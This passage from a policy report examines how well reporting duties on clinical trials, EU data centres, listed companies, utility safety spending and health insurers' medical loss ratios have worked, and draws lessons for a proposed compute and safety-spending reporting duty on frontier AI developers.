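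Companies reported 50 percent of their clinical trials on time, compared with 34 percent for universities and other non-commercial sponsors and 31 percent for the US government, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations*. Experience made a bigger difference, with sponsors that ran many trials reporting 66 percent on time, compared with 21 percent for those with little experience. This gap remained when DeVito and colleagues adjusted for the type of sponsor, the kind of trial and its location.

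Once a trial was overdue, however, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it. A company that normally meets its deadlines may have missed one on purpose, whereas a university may just be disorganised.

### Fines that nobody had to pay

In 2019 the maximum fine for failing to report a clinical trial's results on time was $12,103 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019. TranspariMED's *FDA leaves $10 billion in fines uncollected* (June 2020) used a website that tracks overdue trials to estimate that the total had passed $10 billion, and the FDA had not collected any of it.

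Sponsors never owed these sums. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that the calculation assumes the FDA notified each sponsor the day after it missed its deadline. In practice, the FDA usually sends a preliminary notice first. If that fails, it can send a formal notice, and the sponsor then has 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine. A sponsor could therefore ignore the deadline, wait for the formal notice and report within the 30 days without paying anything.

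Few clinical trial sponsors received a letter from the FDA about their reporting. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The table in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* has a column for the fine in each formal case, which was empty for all eight in July 2026.

The FDA's preliminary notices seem to work, though. For *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) used a freedom-of-information request to obtain every notice sent up to April 2021. Fifty-seven of them concerned missing results, and by August the sponsors had reported in more than 90 percent of those cases. Half of the sponsors that reported after a notice did so within about three weeks. The FDA chose these cases from inspections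 and complaints, so they may not be typical, and some sponsors might have reported anyway. But the sponsors had already missed their deadlines by months or years, so the quick reports suggest that the notices had an effect.

Two papers suggest reasons the FDA sent so few. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that Congress gave the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much medical research, new duties under the 2007 law but no new money for them. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) was written by Robert Califf, who had led the FDA until January 2025, and co-authors who worked there. It explains that the agency must gather evidence that a trial is covered before enforcing the law, and that fewer than 15 percent of the studies registered as starting between 2017 and early 2023 appeared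 to be covered. Some of the evidence is confidential, so a trial that looks overdue to an outsider may not be. The FDA therefore concentrates on cases with the greatest risk to patients or public health.

This is a good reason to be careful about fines, but a weaker reason not to send reminders. The FDA showed this on 30 March 2026 by sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) said that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. DeVito and colleagues' figure for 2019 works out at 36 percent. The methods behind the two figures differ, but together the figures suggest a modest improvement at best.

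The FDA sent 174 preliminary notices in the five years to April 2026, about 35 a year. At that rate, covering this backlog of 3,000 trials would take more than 80 years. The reminders of March 2026 were a step below a preliminary notice, however, and the FDA described them as seeking voluntary compliance. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the reminders, had left the post by June.

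Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a patient-access group, petitioned the FDA to be tougher. The agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can withhold grants from researchers who don't report their trial results, but it had historically declined to do so. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres, recounts that a government audit in August 2022 found NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations.

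According to the survey, the maximum fine is $14,724 per trial per day, or about $5.4 million per trial over a year. A fine of that size could ruin a small research group, but a company like Larkfield, which spends $25 billion a year, spends that much in about two hours.

### Energy reports from European data centres

The European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive, adopted in September 2023, requires data centres to report each year on their energy use, water use, renewable energy and reused waste heat, among other things. According to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's trade association, the duty applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 advanced AI chips would draw well over a hundred times that much power.

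The first EU sustainability reports for data centers, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May. In August 2024, the European Commission still hadn't made the reporting platform publicly available, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024).

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by consultants, found that 770 data centres, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199, had reported data by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline. Reporting varied widely between countries.

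| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 2,199 sites, 770 (35 percent) filed a report, but this isn't a true compliance rate because many of the sites may have been too small to owe one. Of those that filed, 608 said they were above 500 kilowatts. Compliance would be 40 percent if 70 percent of all the sites were above that size, and 69 percent if only 40 percent were. The consultants could not find out which estimate was closer.

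Germany leads partly because its own energy efficiency law, passed in November 2023, set a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, so more of its sites had to report. When only sites above 500 kilowatts are counted, Germany's share falls from 73 to 57 percent, which is still higher than France's 43 percent. Elsewhere in the EU, only a quarter of the estimated sites filed.

National authorities caused some of the gaps. Germany and the Netherlands passed on their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. The directive also leaves penalties to national governments, which had until October 2025 to write most of the directive into their own laws. Some operators therefore probably missed the first reporting deadline before their country had set a penalty.

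Operators also had practical problems, especially when uploading many reports at once. More than half of the sites that reported rent out space, power and cooling to other companies, which own the servers. The site's operator may not know how much work those servers do, and its contracts may forbid it from sharing what it does know. A cloud company that hosts an AI developer would have similar difficulty reporting how the developer uses the chips.

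#### Missing sites and unlikely figures

The Commission could not produce a full list of the operators that had failed to report. No member state could say how many data centres it had, so the consultants estimated the total from industry contacts and sources such as a commercial map on which operators list themselves voluntarily. The public sees only combined figures, so journalists can't identify the missing sites either. In the clinical-trial register, by contrast, anyone can look up an overdue trial and its sponsor.

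Some of the reports that did arrive appear to contain errors. The average site reported that its computing equipment had an installed demand of 17,075 kilowatts and consumed about 15.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That consumption equals an average draw of about 1,760 kilowatts, so the average site would have used only a tenth of its capacity. The medians look more plausible, at about 610 kilowatts out of 1,287, or nearly half. A few sites entering the wrong unit could account for the difference, and the consultants suspected such mistakes elsewhere in the data. A regulator could check AI developers' reports in the same way, by comparing the compute they report with the number of chips they control.

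The Commission responded mainly with guidance. Its page on the scheme, *Energy performance of data centres*, lists a user manual, a guide for operators and a set of common questions, all issued in September 2025. A draft regulation from the European Commission (2026) would also use the reported data to rate each data centre, and the database would issue an electronic label showing the rating. The Commission is also studying minimum performance standards. If customers start asking for the labels, operators will have a commercial reason to file, though a rating based on bad figures could mislead those customers.

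Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, reported in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (September 2026) that confidentiality concerns had compromised the next round of reports, filed in 2025. It also found that doubts about the quality of the data persisted.

### Three duties that stalled

The trial and data-centre duties stayed in force, but three other American duties stopped or stalled before regulators could fully enforce them, each for a different reason.

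The US Treasury largely abandoned a duty on companies to report their owners. At the start of 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, to stop criminals from hiding money behind anonymous companies. More than 30 million existing companies had until the beginning of 2025 to file, and those that deliberately didn't risked a fine of about $600 a day and up to two years in prison. Courts blocked and restored the duty several times that winter. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies, and then exempted every company formed in the United States. It relied on a clause that let it exempt types of company whose reports would not serve the public interest.

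Companies that had waited to file avoided work that early filers had done for nothing. An AI developer that expects a change of policy would have the same reason to wait. The FRONTIER Act would allow for such a change, since its Under Secretary could exempt companies by raising the thresholds.

A lawsuit ended the second duty within weeks. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, which collects American energy statistics, ordered 82 cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use every month. Mining uses large numbers of computers, and the agency had estimated that it used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. The agency used an emergency procedure to skip the public comment period normally required before a new survey, arguing that rising Bitcoin prices and cold weather could strain the grid.

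The mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas trade group sued in February, and a judge temporarily stopped the survey the next day. The agency soon agreed to abandon the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with a public comment period. The companies had objected to the cost and to revealing sensitive information, but the weakest part of the agency's case was its claim of an emergency, which it had made to avoid a comment period of a few months.

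The third duty was delayed while its rule was being drafted. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty would begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a final rule, due by October 2025. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organisations, many of which complained that it was too broad and duplicated other reports. The agency missed the deadline, having already moved its target to May 2026, so for at least three and a half years after the law passed, companies could conceal attacks from the agency without breaking that law.

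The rule clarifying the clinical trials law also came late, nine years after Congress passed the law. A legislature can avoid this wait by putting the main definitions and a first deadline in the statute, but the definitions may be out of date when the first reports arrive. This is a real risk with compute thresholds.

### Companies that sell shares to the public

Listed companies have a much better record. American companies whose shares trade on an exchange must publish audited accounts every year and shorter reports every quarter, and most file on time. The largest must file the annual report within 60 days of the end of their financial year.

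A company that expects to file an annual or quarterly report late must say so publicly, with the reason, no later than one business day after the deadline. It then gets 15 more days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one. If it still doesn't file, the exchange can delist its shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can revoke their registration, which stops brokers from trading them. A company that misses the extended deadline, even briefly, can also lose access for a year to a quick procedure for selling new shares.

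The SEC also checks the reasons companies give for filing late. In 2021 it fined eight companies $25,000 or $50,000 each because their late-filing notices didn't mention that they expected to correct earlier accounts, which was a main reason for the delay. These fines were smaller than the maximum fine for reporting a clinical trial four days late. But investors may sell their shares the day they read that a company can't finish its accounts, and a fall in the share price would also hurt the company's managers, who often own shares.

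A 2002 law also requires the chief executive and finance director to certify each report personally. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. The same law requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years.

Companies that choose to go public accept reporting duties in return for access to public investors' money. Those with poor records, or with secrets they want to keep, can stay private, so the good filing rate partly reflects which companies choose to go public. An AI developer that raises billions from private investors can also stay private. A legislature that wanted similar leverage over that developer would need to control something else the developer wanted.

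### What goes with better filing

The table compares the six duties. The last three show how a duty can fail before anyone enforces it, but they provide little evidence about which enforcement methods work.

| Duty | Maximum penalty | Penalties in practice | Can outsiders identify non-filers? | Regulator's task | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | $14,724 per trial per day | No fines listed | Yes, for most trials | Thousands of trials, with no new money | 41% on time in 2019 |
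| EU data centres | Set by each country | Varies by country | No | Sites that no country had fully counted | 35% of estimated sites |
| Listed companies | Fines, delisting, prison for false certification | Used regularly | Yes | Review every company at least once in three years | Most on time |
| Company ownership | About $600 a day and two years in prison | Enforcement dropped | No | More than 30 million companies | Mostly cancelled |
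| Cryptocurrency survey | More than $10,000 a day | Survey withdrawn | No | 82 companies | Answers destroyed |
| Cyberattacks | Court action after a subpoena | None possible before a final rule | No | About 316,000 organisations | Delayed |

The size of the fine doesn't explain why some groups file more reliably than others. Listed companies file more reliably than trial sponsors, although the SEC's 2021 fines were small compared with what a trial sponsor risks in theory. Among sponsors, the inexperienced ones filed much less often, even though the same daily fine applies to every sponsor and would hurt an inexperienced research group far more than a large drug company.

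The likelihood of being caught seems to matter more than the size of the fine. A trial sponsor that received a preliminary notice faced the same maximum fine as before and usually still had no fine to pay. But the FDA had evidently noticed the missing report and planned to check again in 30 days. The SEC's late notices have a similar effect, because everyone knows within a day or so that a report is missing.

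Identifying companies that don't file helps but isn't enough. Since 2018 the Oxford tracker has named every sponsor with an overdue trial, updated the list frequently and calculated the possible fine, but the share of trials reported on time stayed flat over the first year and a half. Patients don't usually choose a drug by its maker's filing record, so a sponsor loses little by appearing on the list. Investors, however, do act when a company's accounts are missing. Regulators also need to know which companies must file so they can contact them. The FDA could contact 2,200 sponsors at once because it had a register, while the Commission had nothing comparable for data centres.

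Reporting duties depend on the capacity of both regulators and companies. The FDA took on thousands of trials without new money, and Ireland had a legal duty to pass on data before it had a working system to collect it. Sponsors with experience of many trials did best. Califf and colleagues cite interviews with trial staff, who often found the requirements confusing and said that a central office with experience of the register was key to complying. Larkfield could easily afford such an office, but it might not pay for one until someone asked about a missing report.

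Six cases are too few to establish which of these differences causes better filing. In the SEC's case they all occur together, along with ninety years of practice and a strong commercial reason to comply, so removing any one of them might have a small effect or a large one. The cases are also ones that researchers or journalists wrote about, often because something had gone wrong. Duties that companies routinely meet are less likely to attract study.

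The best evidence comes from comparing companies under the same duty, such as sponsors that did and didn't receive a letter from the FDA. But the FDA chose which sponsors to write to, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. It could have learned more in March 2026 by sending its reminders to a random half of the sponsors and to the rest six months later. If the first half had filed much sooner, the letters would have been the likely reason. A regulator of frontier AI developers couldn't run a useful experiment like this, because it would have only five to ten companies to write to, and one stubborn company could change the result.

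## Rules that make utilities and health insurers account for spending on safety or care

California's large energy utilities have to report every year how much they spend on keeping people safe, which none of those six duties required. If they spend less than planned, they have to explain why. American health insurers have to report how much of their customers' premiums they spend on care, and refund the difference if they spend less than a legal minimum.

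### How customers pay for utility safety

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. Its customers can't choose a different network, so the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much it may charge. In a general rate case, PG&E forecasts its costs for the next few years, including the cost of named programmes such as replacing old power lines. Other parties can contest any programme they consider unnecessary, and the CPUC decides which to approve and how much to allow for each. In the 2011 case, it let PG&E collect another $450 million a year, an 8.1 percent increase, according to testimony by the Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2012), the state office that represented utility customers.

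Customers start paying for approved work before the company has done it. PG&E can still move money between most programmes, because a storm may make emergency repairs more urgent than planned replacements. If it spends less than forecast, the difference generally adds to its profit until the next rate case. This rewards a utility for finding a cheaper way to do the work, but also for leaving the work undone, and the amount spent doesn't show which happened.

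### The San Bruno audits

On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a San Francisco suburb, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In its *Opening Brief on Fines and Remedies* (2013), the CPUC's Consumer Protection and Safety Division called it the worst accident of any gas or electric utility in California's history.

Overland Consulting then audited PG&E's safety spending for the regulator. One of its audits covered distribution lines, the small pipes that carry gas to homes and businesses. Associated Press' *Audit* (2013) reports that between 1999 and 2010 PG&E spent over $50 million less on these pipes than it collected for them. Overland couldn't say exactly where the money went, and blamed ineffective executive management.

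Averaged over the 12 years, $50 million is about $4 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $5.6 billion that PG&E was allowed to collect annually just before the 2011 rate case. A gap that small would have gone unnoticed in the company's total spending.

The audit also found that PG&E collected $202 million more for its distribution system from 2003 to 2010 than its permitted profit allowed, according to Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. But this total included unspent money for billing and administration as well as for safety.

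These findings don't show that underspending caused the explosion. The San Bruno pipe was a large transmission line, not one of the distribution lines in this audit (Claims Journal, 2013). PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had spent more on improvements in recent years than it received from customers.

Overland had audited the transmission business earlier. A press report from January 2012, *PG&E diverted safety money for profits, bonuses*, quotes the audit's finding that the low priority PG&E gave pipeline safety in the three years before the explosion was "well outside industry practice". *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, which the consultancy Brattle prepared for the same investigation, found that PG&E's spending on gas transmission and storage had equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts, and it criticised the audit's methods. The two sets of experts disagreed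 about whether PG&E had underspent, even though it was a regulated company with detailed accounts.

In 2015 the CPUC penalized PG&E $1.6 billion for breaking safety and record-keeping rules, not for leaving money unspent. The total included $850 million that shareholders had to provide for pipeline safety work.

### Reports that explain the gap

PG&E began filing spending reports in 2011 as a condition of that year's rate case, according to CPUC's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*. The commission set new reporting requirements in 2014 and refined them in 2019 and 2022. Under these requirements, the utility's variance report gives the authorised and actual spending for each programme related to safety, reliability or maintenance. Where possible, it also gives the planned and completed units of work, such as the number of repairs.

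The utility must explain any large gap between authorised and actual spending, in either direction. For operating expenses, a gap is large if it exceeds $10 million, or if it exceeds both $5 million and 20 percent of the authorised amount. For capital spending, the dollar limits are twice as high. A utility that spent $23 million of an authorised $30 million on inspections would have to explain the unspent $7 million, which is 23 percent. A $7 million shortfall in a $100 million programme would need no explanation. The utility must also explain a gap of more than 20 percent in the units of work, whatever the cost.

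CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) shows how this reporting lets its staff see underspending that a company's total would hide. In 2024 PG&E spent $15.8 billion against an authorised $13.7 billion, 15 percent more. But it spent only $821 million of the $1,135 million authorised for operating and maintaining its gas network, 28 percent less.

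The review looks closely at several programmes with large gaps.

| PG&E programme in 2024 | Authorised | Spent | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing deteriorated power lines | $46.9m | $4.9m | PG&E moved the money to other work |
| Emergency preparedness | $196.5m | $41.1m | PG&E recorded many of the costs under new accounting codes |
| Replacing other worn overhead equipment | $144.9m | $252.2m | Each job cost nearly twice the authorised amount |
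| Dams and waterways | $30.2m | $102.3m | Unforeseen projects, and others delayed from earlier |
| Preventing excess pressure in gas pipes | $0 | $22m | PG&E continued work that the CPUC had declined to fund |

The largest shortfall in the table, for emergency preparedness, comes mainly from bookkeeping. After the rate case, PG&E created a separate set of codes for wildfire work and moved costs such as cameras and precautionary power cuts into it. Staff could confirm this only after asking for a table that matched the old codes to the new ones.

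PG&E spent 74 percent more than authorised on the overhead equipment programme but appears to have done 9 percent less work. The authorised budget assumed a cost of $7,415 per job, based on figures from 2016 to 2018, but the actual cost was $14,149. Dividing the totals by these costs suggests that PG&E completed about 17,800 jobs instead of 19,500. PG&E had forecast $12,677 per job, which was much closer to the actual cost.

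Even units of work can mislead if the definition changes. PG&E planned five jobs in a programme to protect exposed gas pipes from corrosion, and reported 23. Twelve of these were included only because the company had lowered the threshold for classifying recoating as a capital project from 100 feet of pipe to 40.

#### Power lines that PG&E didn't replace

The power-line programme is a more worrying case. PG&E spent about a tenth of the authorised money on replacing lines at risk of falling. It first told the CPUC that it had prioritised strengthening other parts of the network. When staff asked again, it said that most of the money had gone to emergency replacements, new poles and extra capacity. It didn't say how much went to each, so staff couldn't judge whether the decision was sensible.

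The Public Advocates Office, which now represents customers, told the CPUC that PG&E had failed to complete this programme for five years in a row, underspending by $101 million in total. In 2024 the company spent about $220 million more than planned on emergency replacements. The office argues that PG&E is paying for emergencies that planned work would have prevented. The spending figures alone can't prove this, but an independent safety monitor found that PG&E was replacing only about half as many miles of line each year as its own standards required.

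CPUC staff asked when PG&E expected to finish the work. The company declined to answer, noting that the commission had decided in 2022 not to require action plans in these reports. Staff replied that they wanted only an estimated date. In their review, they recommended that PG&E report its transfers and give a rough timetable, but they didn't fine the company or order it to replace the lines.

The earlier reviews may have made it easier for PG&E to put the work off. CPUC's *The 2020 Pacific Gas & Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* concluded that PG&E's report for 2020, the first of the five years in the Public Advocates Office's complaint, complied with the guidance. A utility can comply with a duty to report its spending without doing the work that customers paid for.

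The reviews also come late. PG&E filed its 2024 report in July 2025, and staff finished reviewing it that December, when PG&E had nearly finished another year's work.

#### What later auditors found

In 2023 the California State Auditor reported that state agencies could do more to confirm that utilities had completed the work they charged for, including wildfire prevention. Idyllwild Town Crier's *Audit argues for greater CPUC oversight of utilities costs rate requests* (2023) reports that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) didn't always verify projected costs. The auditor suggested working with the state office that approves utilities' wildfire plans, which could help check particular expenses.

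The same audit found that San Diego Gas & Electric had earned more than its authorised rate of return in 14 of the 17 years from 2006 to 2022. Southern California Edison had done so in only six of those years, and in none of the last six. The San Diego utility's record might reflect good management or work left undone, and the regulator couldn't tell which without checking the work itself.

The problem seems to have continued. Ava Community Energy says in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that the CPUC still doesn't regularly audit whether utilities spend money as authorised, even though the law requires it. Ava warns that customers could pay for the same work more than once. As a public electricity supplier, Ava has an interest in keeping PG&E's charges down, but its complaint matches the state auditor's. The CPUC does carry out some audits, and in June 2026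 it thanked PG&E for agreeing to take corrective action after one.

California has stronger tools for some kinds of spending. A one-way balancing account tracks a programme separately so that customers get back what the utility doesn't spend. PG&E has one for cutting trees near power lines, work that cost $1.3 billion in 2024. The CPUC tightened its conditions for burying power lines in December 2025. According to Energy Central (2025), a project's benefits must at least equal its costs, and the utility can recover its money only if the project does better than the alternatives. Under both rules, the utility can lose money even if it explains its spending.

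### The medical loss ratio

The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, applies a similar idea to a whole industry. It limits how much of their premiums health insurers can keep for administration, marketing and profit. eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* gives the calculation, which in simplified form is:

(claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

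The full formula also accounts for payments that compensate insurers with sicker customers, and it adjusts the ratio for small insurers, whose claims vary more by chance. The minimum ratio is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for large employers' policies.

Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums from individuals and spends $76 million on claims and quality improvement. Before any adjustments, its ratio is 76 percent, which is 4 points below the 80 percent minimum, so it must refund 4 percent of premiums, or $4 million. Taxes and fees are subtracted from premiums before the ratio is calculated. If the insurer paid $5 million in taxes and fees, its ratio would be 76 ÷ 95 = 80 percent, and it would owe nothing.

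An insurer makes this calculation separately for each state and type of customer, using three years of figures so that one unusual year matters less. The rebate rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the insurer to pay any rebate by 30 September of the following year, with interest of at least 10 percent a year if it pays late. The insurer doesn't have to explain the shortfall, and no official has to judge its reasons.

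The federal government also publishes how much insurers owe in rebates in each state, so patients and journalists can see which ones fell short of the spending requirement. For example, CMS's *Issuers Owing Rebates for 2024* shows that Oscar Insurance Company owed about $1.9 million in Iowa.

#### What counts as care

Claims are mostly bills from doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, so someone outside the insurer usually has a matching record. Spending on quality improvement is harder to check because insurers do much of the work themselves. eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality* therefore defines it narrowly. The work must aim to improve health in objectively measurable ways and be based on medical evidence or accepted practice. Discharge planning that helps patients avoid readmission would count.

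Insurers can't count marketing, fraud prevention or work designed mainly to control costs as spending on care, even if patients benefit from it. They also can't count anything the rule doesn't expressly include, unless the health secretary approves it. Doubtful cases are therefore decided against the company, as they would be under Westover and Sheffield's approach to AI capability research.

Mistakes in classifying spending as quality improvement have little effect on an insurer's medical loss ratio, because such spending is only about 1 percent of premiums. An insurer that overstated it by half would raise its ratio by about half a percentage point.

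#### How insurers responded

Many states had minimum ratios before 2010, but they were often low and weakly enforced. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, count 29 states with some form of rule, half of which set minimums of 65 percent or less. In states that required at least 75 percent in the individual market, more than 40 percent of coverage in 2010 was from insurers that fell short. State officials had approved premiums based on forecast claims but didn't enforce the rules when the actual figures came in. California's auditors found a similar weakness in the regulation of utilities.

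The federal rule took effect in 2011. Cicala and colleagues measured its impact by comparing insurers whose ratios had been below the new minimum with those that already met it. They followed 184 insurers in the individual market from 2005 to 2013 and allowed for differences in the two groups' earlier trends. A sudden change in only the first group would suggest that the rule had caused it.

The affected insurers raised their ratios by about 7 percentage points, nearly as much as they needed to. They did so mostly by paying out more in claims, although the rule was meant to make them charge less. Their claims per customer were on average about 7 percent higher than the researchers would have expected without the rule, with the increase growing from 5 percent in the first year to 11 percent by 2013. The study found no lasting effect on premiums. For employers' policies, it estimated a 2 percent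 rise in claims, but that figure is imprecise.

The rule gives insurers less reason to control costs. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $80 million in claims. It could spend $1 million on tougher negotiations with hospitals and cut its claims to $76 million. Without the rule, it would gain $3 million, but under the rule it would have to refund the $4 million it saved and end up $1 million worse off.

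Higher claims may even help an insurer later. The Paragon Health Institute, an advocacy group, points out that they can justify higher premiums, which increase the dollar value of the fixed percentage the insurer can keep. If claims rose to $88 million and premiums to $110 million, the insurer could keep $22 million instead of $20 million. Economists have long seen the same problem in utilities whose profits depend on their costs. Premiums didn't rise this way during the study, but it covered only the first three years.

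Insurers could also have met the minimum by relabelling administrative costs as care. Cicala and colleagues looked for this and found little scope for it. Insurers' adjustments to their claims figures were only about 2 percentage points larger among those that would owe a refund. Administrative spending did fall, which is consistent with insurers working less hard to keep claims down. This evidence is weaker because the detailed figures began only in 2010.

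Sicker new customers probably don't explain the higher claims. Even if the affected insurers had gained 20 percent more customers, the new ones would have needed to cost 42 percent more than the old ones to explain the increase. But the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from insurers paying higher prices and how much from offering better coverage. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. The rule may therefore have helped patients even though it didn't make insurance cheaper.

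#### What the refunds show

Insurers have refunded $14.4 billion since 2012, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026). They paid $1.6 billion in 2025 and, on preliminary figures from July, expected to pay $759 million in 2026. The highest annual total was $2.5 billion, in 2020. By comparison, the FDA has never listed a fine for a missing trial result. Automatic payments are evidently made far more reliably than those an official has to impose.

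The refund total is a poor measure of how well the rule works. An insurer that raises its claims spending to 80 percent of premiums owes no refund, whether its customers received better care or its hospitals just charged more. Refunds also lag behind changes in spending. In 2025 insurers in the individual market spent an average of 93 percent of premiums on claims, but some could still owe refunds for that year because of their results in 2023 and 2024.

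### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI developer sets its own prices, so no regulator has approved a safety budget to compare its spending against. Larkfield could use its own forecast instead, but it would have a reason to forecast too little. A utility has a reason to forecast too much, because a higher forecast lets it charge more, but customers' representatives argue for a lower figure. Larkfield would have no equivalent group arguing for a higher one.

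A refund would also be harder to justify. PG&E's customers paid for particular work, and they live near the power lines PG&E didn't replace. Larkfield's customers paid for a product, while the people its models might harm could be anyone. Refunding its customers would cost Larkfield money but do nothing for most of the people at risk.

The lack of settled accounting categories is at least as serious a problem. Utilities report against programmes that their regulator has already named, and most of the numerator in an insurer's ratio consists of bills from other organisations. AI safety spending is more like insurers' spending on quality improvement, since much of it is internal and people disagree about what counts. But safety spending would make up the whole numerator, so overstating it by half would raise Larkfield's reported safety share by half. The same mistake in quality improvement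 would hardly change an insurer's ratio, because it is a small part of the numerator.

Reporting units of work would also be less useful for AI safety than for utilities. A regulator can send someone to count miles of new power line, but there is no obvious equivalent for a year of alignment research. Larkfield could report how many models it tested for dangerous capabilities, but a quick test would count the same as a thorough one.

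The insurers' response to their minimum is more relevant to AI. A developer that had to spend a fixed share on safety would have less reason to do the work cheaply. If Larkfield were just above the minimum and found a way to monitor its models at half the cost, it would have to spend the savings on other safety work or fall below the minimum. That could be good if it had useful research to fund. Otherwise, the easiest way to comply would be to keep the expensive monitor.

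## How a duty on AI developers could be designed and enforced

A duty to report only figures avoids that problem, because a developer that finds a cheaper monitor can report the saving without breaking any rule. Most of the parts for such a duty already exist in a law or a published proposal, but no government has combined them. Where the design goes beyond a named source, it is a judgement based on how older duties have worked.

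### Who files

The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act is a good starting point. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so Larkfield couldn't stay under the threshold by counting only its initial training run. It also adds a company's spending to that of its affiliates, which stops a developer from avoiding the duty by dividing a large budget among subsidiaries.

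The duty would be better without the bill's revenue test, which can exempt a company that spends heavily. A second compute test would help cover models like GPT-5, whose final training run was probably smaller than its predecessor's. Under the model duty, a company that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would file if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or if all its research in a year used more than 10^27 FLOP. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. The regulator should therefore be able to change both tests, whether to tighten or loosen them.

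Someone also has to know which companies to expect reports from. Any company with enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days could confirm once a year whether it had crossed a threshold. That is about 32,000 of Larkfield's chips:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000

A common objection to reporting rules is that they entrench large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Suppose the records, audit and filing cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of Larkfield's $10 billion research budget, but 6 percent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion over three years. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid this by making the requirements depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The same approach would work here, since a company below the bill's top spending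 threshold, $10 billion over three years, could file a shorter form once a year and skip the quarterly updates. It would still spend more on reporting in proportion to its size than a larger company, but little compared with the price of the chips.

### What they file

The compute schedule would divide a year's chip-hours into research and training, serving customers, and idle or unassigned time. The three would have to add up to all the chip-hours the company owned or rented, so a company that reported less in one category would have to report more in another. Newer chips do more in an hour, so the regulator would publish a conversion rate for each type of chip. The company would also report the FLOP used in every training run above the threshold, estimated from both the hardware and the model's design.

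Another line would show how much research compute AI agents used, in keeping with the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal that DiMolfetta reported. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar measure, the share of internal inference that goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. A company could shift compute for a month to improve that number, so an average over the whole year is safer.

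The safety schedule would have five fixed categories: alignment and interpretability, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, security of model weights, and behaviour training. Companies would report money and chip-hours separately for each. Only the first two categories would count toward the headline safety share, because they are most clearly safety work, but readers who prefer a broader definition could add the others. Monitoring of customers' use would be reported as a share of the compute for serving customers, and everything else as a share of research compute. A company that moved work between categories would have to restate the previous year's figures to match. Such a rule would have made PG&E's new accounting codes much easier to follow.

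The forward plan would cover two years. A forecast for a third year would be of little use in an industry where one company's compute bill quadrupled in a year. Each developer would give single figures for the first year and ranges for the second, so that it doesn't have to claim more certainty than it has.

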